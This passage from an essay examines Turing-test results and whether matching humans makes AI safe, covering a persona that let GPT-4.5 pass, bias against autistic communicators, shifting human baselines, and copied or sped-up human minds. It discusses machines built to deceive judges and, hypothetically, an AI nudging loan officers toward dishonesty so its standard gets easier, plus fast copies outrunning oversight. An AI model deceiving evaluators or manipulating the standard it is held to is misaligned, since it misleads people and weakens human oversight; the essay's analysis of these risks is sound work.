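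Wheeler distinguishes two ways in which a concept can depend on our responses. On the theory above, whether something is red depends only on how it looks to the right people in the right conditions. We first identify water as wet, clear and tasteless, but whether a liquid is water ultimately depends on its chemical make-up, so a liquid could seem like water to everyone and not be water. Wheeler argues that Turing thought of intelligence as more like water, while Proudfoot's reading makes it more like red.

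The distinction is useful for the imitation game whichever of them is right about Turing. "Seems human to these judges" depends on the judges' responses, as "red" depends on observers' responses, which is fine as long as the report identifies the judges. "Is human" is like "water" because every judge could be wrong, and we could check this against the organiser's note. "Is safe" is also like "water", since a bridge can look sound to every normal person who crosses it and then collapse. Comparing humanness with colour is a good answer to the charge that the test is viciously circular, but it doesn't help anyone infer safety from a pass.

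### How a stereotype beats a real person

The persona that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate was a young introvert who used slang and knew internet culture. Kabbach cites Gonçalves's argument that the test requires machines to imitate stereotypes of humans. A simple model shows how a stereotype can beat a real person.

Imagine judges who believe that people write informally. They choose whichever witness is more informal and toss a coin if there is no difference. Half of real people write informally, while the machine, playing its part, does so 95% of the time. It wins outright whenever it is informal and the person isn't, which happens in 47.5% of rounds. In another 50% of rounds the two are alike, and it wins half of those. Its win rate is

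0.475 + 0.25 = 72.5%.

That is close to GPT-4.5's score, though real judges used many other clues. If only 30% of people write informally, the judges' belief is less accurate and the machine's win rate rises to 82.5%. In this model, the less the stereotype resembles real people, the better a machine does by following it. A machine that wrote informally exactly as often as people do would win 50% of its rounds.

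Kabbach's rule is two-sided, so GPT-4.5 would fail for seeming more normal than the average person. Kabbach predicted that models like ChatGPT would be unlikely to pass consistently, because their users want correct answers. Developers could train a model to make mistakes, but Kabbach thought that working out which mistakes normal people make would be a serious scientific challenge. Jones and Bergen needed only a prompt to get GPT-4.5 to pass as human. Matching what judges expect of an ordinary person seems to be much easier than matching ordinary people.

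Their result also bears on a disagreement between Gonçalves and Proudfoot. Gonçalves objected that if the judge's reaction is what counts, engineers should simply build machines to deceive. Proudfoot replied that there is no reason to think such machines would do better in the game than others. The result gives some reason to think they would, since the same model did much better when given a persona. But ELIZA, which has little besides tricks, lost most of its rounds, so a machine still needs some ability to play the part convincingly.

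### People who don't seem human enough

A narrow idea of normal behaviour can also hurt people who don't fit it. In *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025) interviewed and surveyed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like AI such as chatbots and robots. Some assumed that communicating in ways typical of non-autistic people is what distinguishes humans from bots, and built that assumption into their work. Nearly all had overlooked what users and other developers might conclude from their systems about how people should communicate.

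This matters particularly for autistic people, whom others have long compared to robots. Rizvi and colleagues describe robot mentors that teach autistic people to behave in a supposedly more human way. They also cite research in which autistic people got on well with one another, which suggests that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. Earlier work found that AI hiring tools may mistake a lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. A study of 16 people can't show how common these assumptions are among developers, but it shows that some people who decide what "human-like" means hadn't considered whom they were leaving out.

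Turing test results are usually reported as an average, which can hide this problem. Suppose a machine wins exactly 50% of its rounds, which looks like a perfect match. But one in ten human witnesses writes in a literal style that judges find robotic, and these witnesses lose to the machine 80% of the time, while the rest lose about 47% of the time. The average is still 50%, although judges usually pick the machine as the human when it is paired with one of the literal writers. An organiser could discover this by reporting results separately for different groups of witnesses, if she had recruited enough of each.

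Recruiting is also a problem, because most participants in psychology experiments come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Kabbach warns that a test may end up equating normal intelligence with theirs. Recruiting more kinds of people would make the sample more representative, but it wouldn't remove Kabbach's deeper objection that averages describe what people are likely to do rather than everything they can do, which includes things only one person has ever done. This matters for safety too, because the person a bank most needs to worry about may be very unusual.

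### A standard that moves

The reference humans can change even if the organiser recruits them the same way each time. Kabbach argues that people's idea of intelligence shifts as machines improve. Calculators made accurate arithmetic available to nearly everyone, and arithmetic then stopped being part of intelligence tests. Spellcheckers may be having a similar effect on spelling. Kabbach expects language models to change the idea of intelligence again.

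The way people write could change too, if they pick up habits from the chatbots they use, and this would make a chatbot harder to tell from people even if the chatbot stayed the same. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of people's messages and 40% of a chatbot's. The total variation distance for that phrase is 0.3, so a judge who sees one message can be right at most 65% of the time. If half of the population starts using the phrase as often as the chatbot does, the human share rises to 25%, the distance falls to 0.15, and the best possible judge is right only 57.5% of the time.

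The judges might still treat the phrase as a sign of a machine, and they would then mistake more real people for machines. Or people might notice the habit and drop it to avoid sounding like a chatbot, and the distance would grow again.

An organiser can handle changes in style by keeping dated transcripts of human conversations and comparing later machines with both the transcripts and new witnesses. If the machine comes closer to today's witnesses but no closer to the old transcripts, the way people converse has changed. A changing standard is more worrying for conduct than for style. Suppose a bank requires its AI to be as honest as its human loan officers, and the officers begin to follow the AI's advice. If the advice is slightly dishonest, the officers become slightly dishonest too, and it becomes easier for the AI to meet the standard.

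### Whether a human standard is safe enough

Even if an organiser chooses her reference humans well, a machine that matches them in everything it does will deceive people and abuse power about as often as they would. A commenter on Roko's post complained that copying humans only moves the alignment problem to another system, because human organisations regularly work against the people they are supposed to serve and every attempt to design a government without this fault has failed.

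One answer is to copy better people. Another commenter suggested scanning one good person and making the copy a virtual king, and added that if there are many rulers, the organisation has to be good instead. A third thought saints weren't necessary, and would have been satisfied with an AI that had the values of a sexist but otherwise decent uncle.

It is easier to find good people than people whose goodness has been tested by great power. A nurse may have been honest for thirty years but never had the power to shut down a city's electricity. Her record is good evidence of how a copy of her would behave as a nurse, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave if it ran the grid. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever controlled all of humanity. That is reassuring in one respect, but it also means that nobody knows how a person would behave in that position.

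A group of copies of one person also behaves differently from a group of different people. Suppose one person in ten would accept a certain bribe, and a committee of nine decides by majority vote. If the members are chosen at random, the chance that at least five would accept is about 1 in 1,100. If they are all copies of one randomly chosen person, and all respond alike, the chance is 1 in 10. Each copy is as honest as its original, but the committee is over a hundred times more likely to accept the bribe. Courts, auditors and opposition parties protect us partly because they consist of different people, and filling them all with copies of one person would remove much of that protection. Copying someone who would certainly refuse the bribe would solve this problem, but the copies would still share that person's other weaknesses.

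Speed also matters. A copy that thinks a thousand times faster than its original does about six weeks of thinking in an hour. Parliaments and newspapers can restrain a minister partly because she needs time to plan, so they can respond before she finishes. They would find it much harder to restrain a copy of her that fast, even if it had the same character.

Some people want fast copies for this reason. A commenter on Roko's post described a familiar proposal to simulate the best alignment researchers at high speed in a sealed environment and then build whatever superintelligence they recommend. We know roughly what good researchers are like after a few decades among colleagues and friends, but not what they would be like after several centuries in a sealed environment.

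Roko's proof avoids these problems by replacing each person with a copy of that person, so one person never fills nine seats. Companies would have little reason to use AI that way, since much of its appeal is that one good worker can become a million fast ones. Companies that copy one worker many times can't rely on the proof.

Roko answers the complaint about human failings by arguing that even the most pessimistic writers on AI risk would consider an outcome no worse than human rule a great success. This is a strong reply to someone who expects AI to kill everyone. Human governments have been cruel and incompetent, but people have survived them, and a world no worse than that would leave later generations a chance to improve it.

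This reply is weaker for someone who could decide not to build the AI. For that person, a world exactly as good as the present one is no gain, and trying to reach it risks producing copies that are worse than planned. The reply also assumes that the copies work at human speed. Suppose human rulers run a 0.1% risk each year of starting a catastrophic war, and that the risk depends on how many decisions they make. Faithful copies that made decisions a hundred times faster would run a risk of about 9.5% a year. Each decision would be as safe as a human one, but people would have far less time between crises to notice what was going wrong and change the rulers or the rules.
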